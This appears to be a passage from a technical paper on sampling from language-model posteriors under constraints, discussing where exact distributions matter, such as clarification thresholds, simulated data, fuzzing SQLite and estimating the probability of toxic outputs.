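Many users want only the best answer, and a single draw from the posterior is a poor way to get it. Suppose the posterior assigns 40% probability to the correct reading of a question and 30% to each of two incorrect readings. A single draw is right 40% of the time. A program that adds up the weights for each reading and returns the one with the largest total is right every time, if its estimates are good enough to put the correct reading first. It would return the same reading if it estimated the probabilities as 50%, 25% and 25%, so a closer match to the posterior would not improve its answer.

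The accuracies published by Loula and colleagues and Chan and colleagues estimate how often a single draw is right. On questions like this one, that is lower than the accuracy a user could get by taking the most probable reading. Golowich and colleagues point out that the exact wording of a mathematical solution may not matter, and propose looking for weaker measures of error that still capture whether an output is useful. One candidate is the distance between the distributions of final answers, which can be small even when the distributions of full solutions differ greatly.

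### Uses that need the distribution itself

Some applications do need the right proportions. Suppose a program turns questions into database queries and asks the user for clarification whenever no reading has a probability of at least 80%. If two readings had the probabilities of "cold rain" and "light rain", masking would give one of them 90%, and the program would go ahead without asking. The posterior gives them 53% and 47%, so the program should ask. Any decision that weighs the harm from a mistake against its probability also needs the right proportions. The posterior must also be well calibrated, meaning that readings with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time, and this depends on the model and the potential as well as the sampler.

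Simulated data is another example. A developer who wants a thousand realistic customer messages in a fixed format would like each topic to be as common as it is among the valid messages the model writes without masking. Masking can make one topic several times too common, and if the developer uses the messages to estimate how often a program fails, the error carries over to the estimate. Selecting the best messages would not help, because even a collection of excellent messages can be unrepresentative.

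It is less clear that a closer match helps when the text is test input for finding bugs. Test inputs should be varied, so a sampler that keeps returning one string is useless. But a representative sample contains many ordinary inputs and few unusual ones. If the inputs that trigger a bug have a total posterior probability of one in a thousand, a hundred exact samples have less than a 10% chance of including one. In the fuzzing experiment with SQLite, the revisions that came closest to the posterior reached slightly fewer branches of the code than those further from it. A developer looking for bugs may therefore prefer a flatter distribution than the posterior. Estimating how often typical users will meet a bug still requires the posterior.

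Estimating Z depends most directly on accurate inference. In Zhao and colleagues' search for toxic stories, Z is the probability that the unaided model writes a story the classifier would flag. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may need that probability but not the stories. Good samples would not make up for an estimate that is a hundred times too low.
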